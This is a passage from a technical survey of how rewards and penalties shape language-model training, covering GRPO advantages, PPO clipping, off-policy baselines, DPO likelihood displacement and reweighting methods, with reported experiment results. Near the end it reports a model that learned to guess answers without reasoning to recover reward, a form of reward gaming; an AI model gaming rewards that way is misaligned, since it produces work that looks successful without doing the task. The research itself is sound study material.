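As in that example, the positive and negative totals balance, but each response with the rarer outcome has a larger weight. GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This keeps the totals balanced but multiplies the advantages by about 3 in a group with seven successes and by 2 in a group with four. Lambert describes the extra weight on lopsided groups as a trade-off, since a prompt that gets only one correct answer may be the most worth learning from.

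Safety violations are rare in a well-trained model. If a model complies with a type of harmful request 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight responses contain no violation. All the advantages in those groups are zero, so the refusals get no reinforcement. About 7% of groups contain exactly one violation, which gets an advantage of −0.875, while each of the seven refusals gets +0.125. Violations therefore account for half the gradient mass, although they make up only 1% of responses.

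A developer can change how often groups with both right and wrong answers enter training. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full. At a violation rate of 1%, this would mean generating about 13 groups for every one kept.

In the two-response example, the choice of baseline also affects how much noise sampling adds. Under penalties alone, a batch of 100 responses has a 37% chance of containing no compliance and so teaching the model nothing. Under rewards alone, nearly every response contributes a small, similar push. With a baseline of 0.01, every response contributes exactly the same push, so sampling adds no noise. The usual baseline, the average reward of 0.99, makes the push from one compliance 9,801 times as large as the push from one refusal.

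Real models are less extreme because they have thousands of ways to refuse. Each sampled refusal has a sizeable gradient, but most of it raises the probability of that refusal's wording relative to other refusals, and this part cancels out only over many samples. The baseline that minimises noise in the gradient estimate is the average reward with each response weighted by its squared gradient length. Decugis and colleagues point out that this equals the plain average only if successes and failures have gradients of similar length, and that language models' failures are often longer and differ from successes in how predictable their text is.

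### Response length and the optimizer

Balanced advantages may become unbalanced when the loss spreads them over tokens. For example, suppose a success of 200 tokens has an advantage of +0.5 and a failure of 1,000 tokens has −0.5. The original GRPO loss averages over the tokens within each response, so each token has a weight of 0.0025 in the success and 0.0005 in the failure. *DAPO* reports that this under-penalizes long, rambling failures and lets response length grow. It instead averages over all tokens in the group, which gives every token equal weight but gives the failure five times the total weight of the success. Under either rule, a difference in length between good and bad answers makes rewards and penalties unequal, per token under the original loss and in total under DAPO's.

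The null hypothesis of equal and opposite effects also assumed plain gradient descent. Most language-model training uses Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. Because that estimate depends on the gradients, the step is not linear in them, and two baselines with the same average gradient can give different average steps.

Decugis and colleagues analyze how training affects tokens that the model never samples. Each success lowers these tokens' logits slightly and each failure raises them slightly, in proportion to the tokens' probabilities. These changes cancel if the advantages sum to zero. If penalties outweigh rewards, a small net increase remains. It would be negligible under plain gradient descent because the probabilities are tiny, but Adam rescales the updates, so the logits of all the unsampled tokens rise by about the same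 amount. If rewards outweigh penalties, the logits all fall instead.

### What PPO clipping stops and what it lets through

Generating responses is expensive, so developers often take several gradient steps on the same batch. After the first step, the model in training is no longer the one that wrote the responses. PPO (proximal policy optimization) follows this drift with a ratio $\rho$ for each token, its current probability divided by its probability when the response was generated. For a token with advantage $A$, it maximizes

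$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big) .$$

With the usual $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, the clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. When the minimum is a clipped value, the token's gradient is zero. Otherwise the gradient is $\rho A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, where $\rho$ is the ratio and $A$ is the advantage. GRPO clips the same way.

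| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Pushes up, with weight below $0.8A$ | Pushes up | Stops |
| Negative advantage | Stops | Pushes down | Pushes down, with no limit on the weight |

Clipping stops an update only when the token's probability has already moved far enough in the intended direction. If it has moved the other way, the update is still weighted by the ratio of the token's current probability to its old one. This ratio shrinks the update for a rewarded token that has become less likely, but enlarges it without limit for a penalized token that has become more likely. Liu and Chen (2026), in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*, call the second case the method's one unbounded blind spot. If updates on other responses have raised a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.05, any penalty on it has five times its original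 weight.

They argue that GRPO is more exposed to this than PPO because GRPO gives every token in a failed response the same negative advantage, including sound steps before the error. In their experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, limiting the ratio in all four corners raised average accuracy on competition mathematics from 17.5% to 20.7%.

Dual clipping is an older way to bound the loss when a penalized token has become much more likely. It sets a floor of $cA$ on the objective when the advantage $A$ is negative, commonly with $c = 3$. *AsyncWebRL* (2026) uses it to train web-browsing agents on responses that earlier versions of the model generated, where one token with a tiny original probability could otherwise dominate the loss. But the floor is flat, so with $c = 3$ the gradient is zero once a penalized token has become more than three times as likely. The tokens that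 have risen most therefore get no penalty. CISPO, a variant that Lambert describes, limits the probability ratio but keeps the gradient, so these tokens would still get a penalty of bounded size.

For rewarded tokens the main complaint is that clipping stops them too soon. A limit of 1.2 lets a token of probability 0.01 rise only to 0.012 on one batch. A token of probability 0.9 could rise to 1.08, which is impossible, so for that token there is effectively no limit. *DAPO* gives this example and reports that the tokens stopped by the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. On the other side, the lower limit applies to every token, so 0.9 can fall to 0.72 and 0.01 to 0.008. Clipping thus restrains penalties on likely tokens but not rewards for them, and it restrains both on unlikely ones. (These limits are approximate, because a single large step can overshoot them.)

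*DAPO* raises the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8, on the grounds that loosening the lower limit would drive the probability of unlikely tokens to zero. The new limits favour rewards, but less in log-probability than the raw factors suggest, because the exact counterpart of 0.8 on that scale is 1.25. The original limits favoured penalties, since a factor of 1.2 raises log-probability by 0.18 and a factor of 0.8 lowers it by 0.22. A token that rises to the upper limit on one batch and falls to the lower limit on the next ends at 96% of its starting probability under the original limits and at 102% under the new ones.

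With an upper limit of 1.28 on the ratio, a token with probability 0.01 can still rise only to 0.0128. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *UP* that any fixed limit on the ratio leaves rare but correct steps almost no room to grow. They remove the upper limit for rewarded tokens and drop the ratio from the weight on those tokens, so that half of the update becomes REINFORCE again. Penalized tokens keep both the lower limit and dual clipping. *DCPO* (2025) instead widens the limits for rare tokens in both directions, so a rare token's probability can halve on one batch, whereas the fixed limit would stop it after a 20% fall.

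PPO and related methods clip some updates, and the effect differs between positive and negative advantages. This creates an asymmetry that the formula for the advantage doesn't show. Its size depends on how many steps developers take on each batch, because on the first step every ratio of new to old probabilities is 1 and no updates are clipped.

### Stale data and the lowered baseline

The baseline cancels because the gradients average to zero over the current model's own responses. If the responses come from another distribution $\mu$, such as an older version of the model, the gradients no longer average to zero and the baseline affects the average update. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) proves that a positive baseline pushes the model away from $\mu$ and a negative one pulls it towards $\mu$.

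Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, maximize the average of $(r(y) - V)\log \pi_\theta(y)$ over responses from a behavior policy $\mu$, with a baseline $V$ that the developer chooses. With rewards of 1 and 0, the model imitates successes and ignores failures when $V$ is 0, and learns only from failures when $V$ is 1. They prefer a low $V$ because a model has less to learn from another model's mistakes, which it may be unlikely to make anyway. Penalties on stale data also don't fade as they do on-policy.

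If each response has its own logit, the method changes the logit of response $y$ at a rate proportional to

$$\mu(y)\,(r(y) - V) \;-\; (\bar r - V)\,\pi_\theta(y) ,$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward under $\mu$. While $V$ is below $\bar r$, the second term is a brake that grows with the response's probability, and training settles at a stable mixture. When $V$ equals $\bar r$, the brake vanishes. Each logit then moves at a constant rate for ever, and the fastest-growing one takes all the probability. Above $\bar r$ the term changes sign and adds to the growth of whatever is already likely.

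For $V$ below $\bar r$, Arnal and colleagues derive the final probabilities:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \mu(y)(r(y)-V) - \tau\big)}{\bar r - V} ,$$

with $\tau$ set so that they add up to 1. Suppose the old model gave one correct answer 50% of the time, a second correct answer 20% of the time and a wrong answer 30% of the time, so that $\bar r$ is 0.7.

| $V$ | First correct answer | Second correct answer | Wrong answer |
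|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 29% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

All three settings eliminate the wrong answer, but raising the baseline also eliminates the model's second correct answer. In a simulation with 100 possible choices, Arnal and colleagues found that many remained until the baseline $V$ reached the average reward of about 0.54, when all but one disappeared.

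Arnal and colleagues found similar behavior in language models when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems with rewards of 1 and −1, updating the model that generated the responses only every 250 steps. All seven runs that used the group average as the baseline collapsed, and lowering the baseline by 0.1 made training more stable. They suggest this small shift as a general precaution but note that larger experiments are needed.

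It is less clear that the shift works by favouring positive feedback. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the advantage of every response, good or bad. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, the shifted advantages are all +0.1 and training reinforces the wrong answers. Yao and colleagues therefore interpret the shift as a term for imitating the older model, which limits how far the new one can move. Cao and colleagues interpret it as a form of pessimism, the principle that a learner should be cautious where its data are sparse. These descriptions refer to the same term, so we can't use the algebra to choose between them.

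Multiplying only the penalties by a factor below 1 would distinguish the explanations better, because it produces no update from a group of responses that all receive the same reward. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) treats the two adjustments as closely related under right-or-wrong rewards but compares them as distinct methods.

Le Roux and colleagues object that a lower baseline stabilizes training by partly ignoring failures, which limits what the model can learn from old data. Their alternative keeps rewarded responses at full weight, even those that have become unlikely, and multiplies each penalty by the response's current probability divided by its probability under the old model $\mu$, with this ratio capped at 1. If a failure had probability 0.1 under $\mu$ and has probability 0.01 now, its penalty shrinks to a tenth. Penalties therefore fade as failures become less likely,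 as they do on fresh data.

Clipping may matter more than any of these corrections for staleness. Yao and colleagues find that clipping stabilizes GRPO training much more than the ratio does, and that developers can often set the clipping limits far wider than usual without losing stability.

### Rewards that weigh bad outcomes more

Developers can make bad outcomes count for more by changing the reward. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) do this with a transformation based on economists' models of diminishing returns. Below a chosen threshold, the transformation multiplies the reward's distance from the threshold by a penalty factor. Above the threshold, the reward grows only logarithmically. In their best setting, the threshold is 0 and the factor is 2, so a reward of −1 becomes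 −2, a reward of 1 becomes 0.69 and a reward of 3 becomes 1.39.

This changes the differences between rewards, so it also changes the optimum. The gap between rewards of −1 and 1 grows from 2 to 2.69, while the gap between 1 and 3 shrinks from 2 to 0.69. The optimal model therefore puts more weight on avoiding harmful responses and less on making acceptable ones even safer.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2B, using separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness and transforming only the harmlessness reward. Excluding ties, a larger Gemma model acting as judge preferred the resulting model to one trained on the untransformed rewards in 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. When they removed the extra penalty on harmful responses but kept the logarithm, helpfulness dropped severely because the model dodged questions, so the penalty was not the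 cause of the evasiveness.

The result concerns which behavior maximizes reward, which is separate from whether the feedback on a given response is positive or negative. If one response to a prompt has a transformed reward of −2 and the others have −4, the first is above the baseline, so training makes it more likely. A reward scale that treats harm as twice as bad can therefore still reinforce a harmful response.

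## Controlled experiments on preference pairs

The first-order rule for DPO shows when a chosen response must lose probability, but not which other responses gain it. In 2024, several groups reported such losses and suggested different causes, including limited model capacity and the training on demonstrations that usually precedes DPO. Razin and colleagues tested these explanations by reducing the problem to one prompt and one-word answers.

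### One prompt, one-word answers

The prompts came from Persona, a dataset of statements with which a model must agree or disagree. Razin and colleagues picked a pair of tokens, such as "No" and "Never", trained the model for one pass to give the chosen token, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. They repeated this with ten prompts per pair and recorded the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training:

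| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", a variant of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
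| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "sure" |

The chosen token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the only tokens that gained notable probability were variants of the chosen word, such as the same word with a space in front. Razin and colleagues call this benign displacement. When the two tokens had similar meanings, words with the opposite meaning also gained probability, which they call catastrophic displacement. For example, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" could make it answer "Yes".

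A single prompt can't exhaust the capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model, and the probability of the chosen tokens also fell in models that had not been trained on demonstrations. So neither limited capacity nor earlier training on demonstrations is necessary for the fall, although Razin and colleagues also prove that more training samples can make it worse.

### How penalizing "Never" can promote "Yes"

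The last layer of a language model computes the logits from an internal vector called the hidden embedding, $h$. Each token $z$ has its own vector, the unembedding $W_z$, and its logit is the inner product $W_z \cdot h$. A DPO step on a pair of single tokens moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, which changes the logit of every token in proportion to

$$W_z \cdot (W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}) .$$

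Suppose unembeddings have only two coordinates, and the first measures how strongly a token expresses denial. Let "No" be (1, 0), "Never" (1.2, −1) and "Yes" (−1, 0.5). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−0.2, 1). Most of the denial cancels because both words express it, and the remainder points slightly towards agreement because "Never" is the stronger denial. Moving $h$ by exactly this difference has the following effect:

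| Token | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | −0.20 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Never (rejected) | −1.24 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Yes | +0.70 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

After the step, "No" is 48 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, so the loss has fallen, but the probability of "Yes" has more than doubled.

The same step also adds a multiple of $h$ to the chosen token's unembedding vector and subtracts the same multiple from the rejected token's. This raises the chosen token's logit, lowers the rejected token's and leaves the others unchanged. If $h$ were fixed, each token would in effect have an independent logit, and the chosen token could only gain probability.

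Ren and Sutherland had suggested that the squeezing effect causes displacement, the fall in the chosen response's probability. Razin and colleagues correct this explanation by proving that, with fixed features, the reward on the chosen token offsets the squeezing effect. The probability can fall only if the internal representation that the responses share changes.

### CHES, a score for risky pairs

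For longer responses, the analysis involves the hidden embeddings at every position. Let $h^+_k$ be the hidden embedding after the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of the chosen response, and define $h^-_k$ in the same way for the rejected response. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\text{CHES} = H^+ \cdot H^- - \|H^+\|^2, \qquad H^+ = \sum_k h^+_k, \quad H^- = \sum_k h^-_k .$$

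The CHES score is high when the model represents the two responses similarly. If $H^+$ is (3, 1), an $H^-$ of (4, 1) gives a score of 13 − 10 = 3, while an $H^-$ of (−1, 3) gives 0 − 10 = −10. The theory predicts that the chosen response's probability is more likely to fall in the first pair. CHES simplifies the full formula, in which each product of embeddings has its own coefficient. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients are mostly positive and set them all to 1.

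To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large dataset of general instructions, and trained separate models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The probability of the chosen responses always fell further in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the groups with the lowest scores. Two simpler measures, the number of edits that turn one response into the other and the similarity of the final hidden embeddings, didn't predict the falls.

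They then applied CHES to the refusal training described earlier, in which DPO more than halved the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A judge model had labelled each response as a refusal or not, and a reward model had picked the winner when both responses in a pair had the same label. Breaking those ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's choices did not cause the drop in refusals.

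For filtering, they divided $H^+$ and $H^-$ by the lengths of the responses. Nearly all hidden embeddings in these models have positive inner products, so without this adjustment the score rises when the rejected response is longer. Pairs of two refusals, or of two compliant answers, tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding a supervised term for the chosen response to the loss also raised refusal rates, but by less. Filtering still worked when they kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates dropped again when they kept more.

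Filtering thus left mostly pairs in which a refusal beats compliance. This suggests that the failure came from using DPO to distinguish two refusals, not from penalties in general. Razin and colleagues don't claim that catastrophic displacement is universal, and they note that developers had used DPO successfully to improve instruction following. For such tasks, many answers are acceptable, so lost probability can go to another good one. In mathematics, few answers are correct, so almost any displacement does harm.

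### When both log-probabilities move together

The small-step rule of Yuan and colleagues gives a related condition. They call the effect gradient entanglement, because the change in each response's log-probability depends on the gradient of the other. Depending on the overlap between the chosen gradient $g^+$ and the rejected gradient $g^-$, a step has one of three results:

| Overlap $g^+ \cdot g^-$ | Chosen | Rejected |
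|---|---|---|
| Below both $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$ and $\lVert g^-\rVert^2$ | Rises | Falls |
| Between them, with $g^-$ longer | Falls | Falls further |
| Between them, with $g^+$ longer | Rises | Rises less |

CHES has the same form as the condition for a falling chosen response, with summed hidden embeddings in place of gradients.

The condition treats the two labels symmetrically. If a rater reversed the preference, the first gradient step would be the exact opposite, so to first order, two responses that had both become less likely would both become more likely. The "rejected" label alone therefore can't explain why both responses often become less likely. Rejected responses must differ from chosen ones in some way that gives them larger gradients. Response length is one possible difference, since in the pairs that Razin and colleagues found most prone to displacement, the rejected response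 was often longer.

Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of shared text by training GPT-2 small to classify the sentiment of tweets. The chosen answer gave the right label and the rejected answer gave the wrong one. The chosen answer gained probability when both answers were one word long, but lost it when both continued with the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement". Longer shared endings led to larger losses. The gradients for the tokens "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for identical words were closely aligned, so the penalty on the shared words cancelled much of the reward on them.

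However, the Persona experiments showed that one-word answers are not always safe. Counting shared words is a poor substitute for measuring how the model represents them, which may be why the number of edits failed as a predictor on ordinary data.

If a method gives the chosen response a weight of $d^+$ and the rejected response a weight of $d^-$, the conditions become

$$g^+\!\cdot g^- \le \frac{d^+}{d^-}\,\|g^+\|^2 \;\;\text{(chosen rises)}, \qquad g^+\!\cdot g^- \le \frac{d^-}{d^+}\,\|g^-\|^2 \;\;\text{(rejected falls)} .$$

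Raising the relative weight of the chosen response makes the first condition easier to meet and the second one harder. Take squared lengths of 4 and 9 and an overlap of 5. With the rejected weight at 1, the changes in log-probability, up to a common factor, are:

| Chosen weight | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −4 |
| 1.5 | +1 | −1.5 |
| 2 | +3 | +1 |

At a weight of 1 both responses fall, and at a weight of 2 both rise. The middle row uses the ratio of the two gradient lengths, 3 to 2. Yuan and colleagues recommend this weighting because it satisfies both conditions however much the gradients overlap. But it can't separate responses whose gradients are parallel. It would leave both responses unchanged in the earlier example of the polite and blunt refusals, where every response depended on one number.

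Yuan and colleagues compared several existing methods on the summarization dataset TL;DR and found the predicted pattern. DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses, while methods that add a term for the chosen response consistently raised its log-probability.

### What later work has found

The experiments of 2024 used models that are small by current standards, and researchers have since found that the size of the effect varies widely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* measured how far DPO moved the log-probability of held-out chosen responses on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. The log-probability fell by 11.90 for Pythia-410M, as mentioned earlier, by 6.24 for Qwen1.5-7B, and by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, it rose by 1.13 for LLaMA-7B. The two 7-billion-parameter models behaved very differently on the same data, so model size alone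 doesn't determine displacement.

The effect also occurs in models that take images as input. *ACPO* (2026) tracked the implied reward of chosen responses in such a model and found that under DPO it rose at first but declined markedly after step 1,000. A short run could miss this decline. *ACPO*'s remedy is to hold the chosen reward steady and direct most of the optimization pressure at suppressing the rejected response.

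Researchers still disagree about what to do with the pairs responsible. Razin and colleagues discarded at least 85% of theirs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) instead removes difficult pairs from DPO and uses them for supervised training. With Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback, this beat two established remedies, including DPO with an added supervised term. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also argues that such pairs contain useful information. Its method looks for small parameter changes that make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, which is a stricter requirement than widening the margin between them.

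*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes how the objective measures distance from the reference model. The change is meant to counter displacement, DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both responses to zero, which was still an open problem in 2026.

### Chosen quality and rejected quality

The experiments so far measure probabilities. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, asked which response matters more for the quality of the trained model. They collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model from best to worst, and trained Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT on different combinations. For UltraFeedback, with about 42,000 prompts, they obtained these scores on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers and corrects for length, and on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness:

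| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | 12.7 | 46.8 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 56.1 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 61.3 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 62.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 58.7 |

Improving the quality of the chosen response from low to best raised the AlpacaEval score by 10.7 points, while lowering the quality of the rejected response from high to worst raised it by 2.9 points.

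A second experiment kept the chosen responses identical and varied only the rejected ones, which changed the AlpacaEval score by 0.8 to 1.4 points. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses constant raised the score by 7.1 to 8.7 points. The contrast remains after adjusting for the different sizes of these quality changes. Each one-point increase in the chosen responses' quality, as scored by the reward model, was associated with a gain of 2.3 to 4.0 points on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.3 to 0.9 points for each one-point decrease in the rejected responses' quality.

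This result can be consistent with the claim by Cho and colleagues that rejected responses dominate DPO, because the two concern different quantities. Pan and colleagues varied the quality of the responses, but every pair still contained a rejected response with the same weight as the chosen one. Replacing a poor rejected response with a worse one may leave its gradient just as large. A rejected response can therefore account for most of the change in log-probability even though its quality has little effect on what the model writes. Pan and colleagues' rankings also don't measure similarity, which decided the outcome in the refusal experiments.

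They derive a case in which the rejected responses contribute almost nothing. The chosen responses are a fixed set of good ones, and the current model writes the rejected ones. At the start of training, and for as long as $\beta$ times the margin stays small, every pair has a weight near 1/2. Gradients of log-probability average to zero over a model's own responses, so the terms that lower the probability of rejected responses nearly cancel, while those that raise the probability of chosen responses remain. DPO then approximates supervised training on the chosen responses, plus a pull towards the reference model.

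The experiment supported this. On UltraFeedback, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8 for supervised training on the same chosen responses. On Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7. Rejected responses therefore dominate mainly when the data is off-policy. None of these benchmarks measures refusal, so the finding that the quality of chosen responses matters more than the quality of rejected ones may not hold for safety training.

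### Four ways to rebalance DPO

If the rejected response has the larger gradient, a developer can give it less weight or give the chosen response more. Four recent methods do one or both, but they adjust the weights at different times.

| Method | Change to the weights | Models | Reported result, DPO → variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate-DPO | Reduces the rejected weight once that response is improbable | Four models, 410M to 7B | Chosen log-probability, Pythia-410M: −11.90 → +1.17 |
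| Bounded-DPO | Halves the rejected weight at the start, then reduces it towards zero | Qwen2.5-0.5B and 7B | Instruction following: 25.25 → 27.15 and 72.73 → 74.28 |
| AdaDPO | Raises the chosen weight, up to double, as the margin grows | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2: 46.4% → 48.3% |
| Balanced-DPO | Gives the likelier response more weight | Llama 7B | Safe responses: 68.2% → 86.2% |

Gate-DPO, the method in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate that depends on $s$, the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities:

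$$\text{gate} = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.1)\big) .$$

At $s = 0.2$ the gate is 0.99, which leaves the penalty almost unchanged, but at $s = 0.05$ the gate is 0.08 and the penalty is much smaller. The smaller penalty also slows the growth of the margin in the loss, so the shared weight fades later and the reward on the chosen response lasts longer.

The log-probability of chosen responses rose in all eight combinations of model and dataset. On Pythia-410M, the log-probability of unrelated responses fell by 1.42 instead of 27.55. The margin grew by 8.48 instead of 14.45, so the model separated the pairs less sharply. Evidence about the text is limited. Judge models preferred the gated versions in 52.0% to 68.7% of comparisons, on only 30 prompts.

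The same experiments show another remedy besides lowering the weight on the rejected response. On Pythia-410M, a calibration term that ties the implied reward to a fixed target changed the fall of 11.90 to a gain of 1.03 without any gate. Extra supervised training before DPO didn't help, and the fall was 12.20.

Bounded-DPO, from Cho and colleagues, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture:

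$$\pi_{\text{mix}} = \lambda\,\pi_\theta + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}} .$$

When $\lambda$ is 0.5, driving the rejected probability to zero can only halve the mixture, so any further drop in the loss must come from raising the chosen response's probability. The rejected response starts with half the weight of the chosen one, and its weight falls to about an eleventh of the chosen one's by the time its probability is a tenth of the reference value. For a single pair, Cho and colleagues prove that the chosen response keeps at least half its original probability as long as the loss never rises.

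On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, the 0.5-billion-parameter model improved from 27.45 to 29.95. Adding a supervised term to DPO gave 26.91, slightly worse than DPO alone. Cho and colleagues note that at common settings this term pushes the chosen response at least ten times as hard as DPO does, and that its share grows during training. They ran each configuration once, so gains of two points could partly be due to chance.

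The argument for AdaDPO depends on the choice of coordinates, but the method can still help because it raises the weight on the chosen response in the actual gradient. Chen and colleagues tried 16 combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ for each method, and AdaDPO scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 in 13 of them. The methods were indistinguishable on two other benchmarks. Chen and colleagues distinguish gradient imbalance from displacement and leave open whether AdaDPO reduces displacement.

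Only Balanced-DPO comes with a test of safety. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, weight the chosen response by

$$\lambda = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y^-)}{\log \pi_\theta(y^+) + \log \pi_\theta(y^-)}$$

and the rejected response by $1 - \lambda$. If the two log-probabilities are −100 and −150, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Their theory assumes that the gradients of different responses' logits barely overlap, which is close to the independent-logit case where displacement can't occur. The weighting may work for another reason. Long rejected responses have low log-probabilities and often long gradients, so the formula tends to shift weight in the direction that Yuan and colleagues recommend.

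On SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, the share of safe responses rose by 18 points and the helpfulness score also rose. On Anthropic's dialogues, the share rose from 78.3% to 81.9%. Part of the gain may be unrelated to balance, because Balanced-DPO's two weights add up to 1, whereas DPO gives each response a weight of 1. Equal weights would therefore amount to DPO with half the $\beta$ and a looser tie to the reference model.

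A simpler variant in the same paper avoids this problem. It leaves the rejected weight at 1 and multiplies the chosen weight by up to 1.3 when the chosen response is more likely than the rejected one, which raised the share of safe responses from 68.2% to 77.7%. When Ma and colleagues also let the chosen weight drop below 1 for pairs in which the rejected response was more likely, the share was 67.6%, no better than DPO. They report that training was unstable in this second version, which may have affected the result, but the comparison suggests that the benefit came from extra weight on chosen responses rather than from balance itself.

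## Experiments that train on one kind of feedback or reweight the two

With unlimited fresh data and plain gradient descent, rewarding only the successful responses to a prompt would give the same average update as penalizing only the failed ones. Researchers have trained language models both ways, and the resulting models differ considerably.

### Successes alone or failures alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models on 7,500 mathematics problems with checkable answers from the MATH dataset. Each model wrote eight answers to each problem. In one run, the model trained only on the correct answers, with a reward of +1, and in another it trained only on the incorrect ones, with a reward of −1.

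They scored the results with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} ,$$

where the fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. With 2 correct answers out of 8, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 79%. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@4 of 50%. A model that solves every problem half the time also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@4 is 94%. Scores at large $k$ therefore reward a model for keeping several approaches available.

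For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Zhu and colleagues obtained these scores on MATH and on AIME 2025, a harder competition:

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME, pass@1 | AIME, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, successes weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

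Training on failures alone never rewarded a correct answer, yet it raised pass@1 on MATH by 12.5 points and cost nothing at 256 attempts. Training on successes alone raised pass@1 almost as much but made the model less diverse. On MATH it was behind the untrained model at only four attempts, with 81.6 against 83.7. Its entropy dropped quickly, while the entropy of the failure-only model stayed close to where it had started. (AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a difference of 3.3 points at pass@256 is a single problem.)

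The second model, Qwen3-4B, can write long reasoning before it answers, but Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with this "thinking mode" off. On MATH, failure-only training reached 94.0 at pass@1 and 98.0 at pass@64, about the same as GRPO's 93.9 and 98.2. The original model with thinking mode on scored 94.5 and 97.8, so the training mostly gave access to an ability the model already had. Success-only training did not improve the model and lowered its scores on MATH.

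Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the gradient of a penalty, which moves probability to other tokens in proportion to how likely they already are. They add that a penalty barely changes tokens that already have probability near 1, which protects ordinary grammar in wrong answers, but a reward barely changes those tokens either. A clearer difference is that failure-only training stops on a problem once the model always solves it, while success-only training continues. With eight samples, the gradients don't cancel exactly, so each update still raises the probability of whichever wordings the model happened to produce.

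Training only on failures noticeably reduced performance after hundreds of gradient steps. Keeping the successes at a tenth of their usual weight prevented the decline.

### Three models, two of them harmed

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models and found that the result depends on the model:

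| Model | Successes only | Failures only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improves, but less than with both | Improves, but less than with both |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Reward drops sharply, then recovers as the model learns to guess answers without reasoning | Reward fluctuates and the text becomes garbled |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning deteriorates | Reasoning deteriorates |

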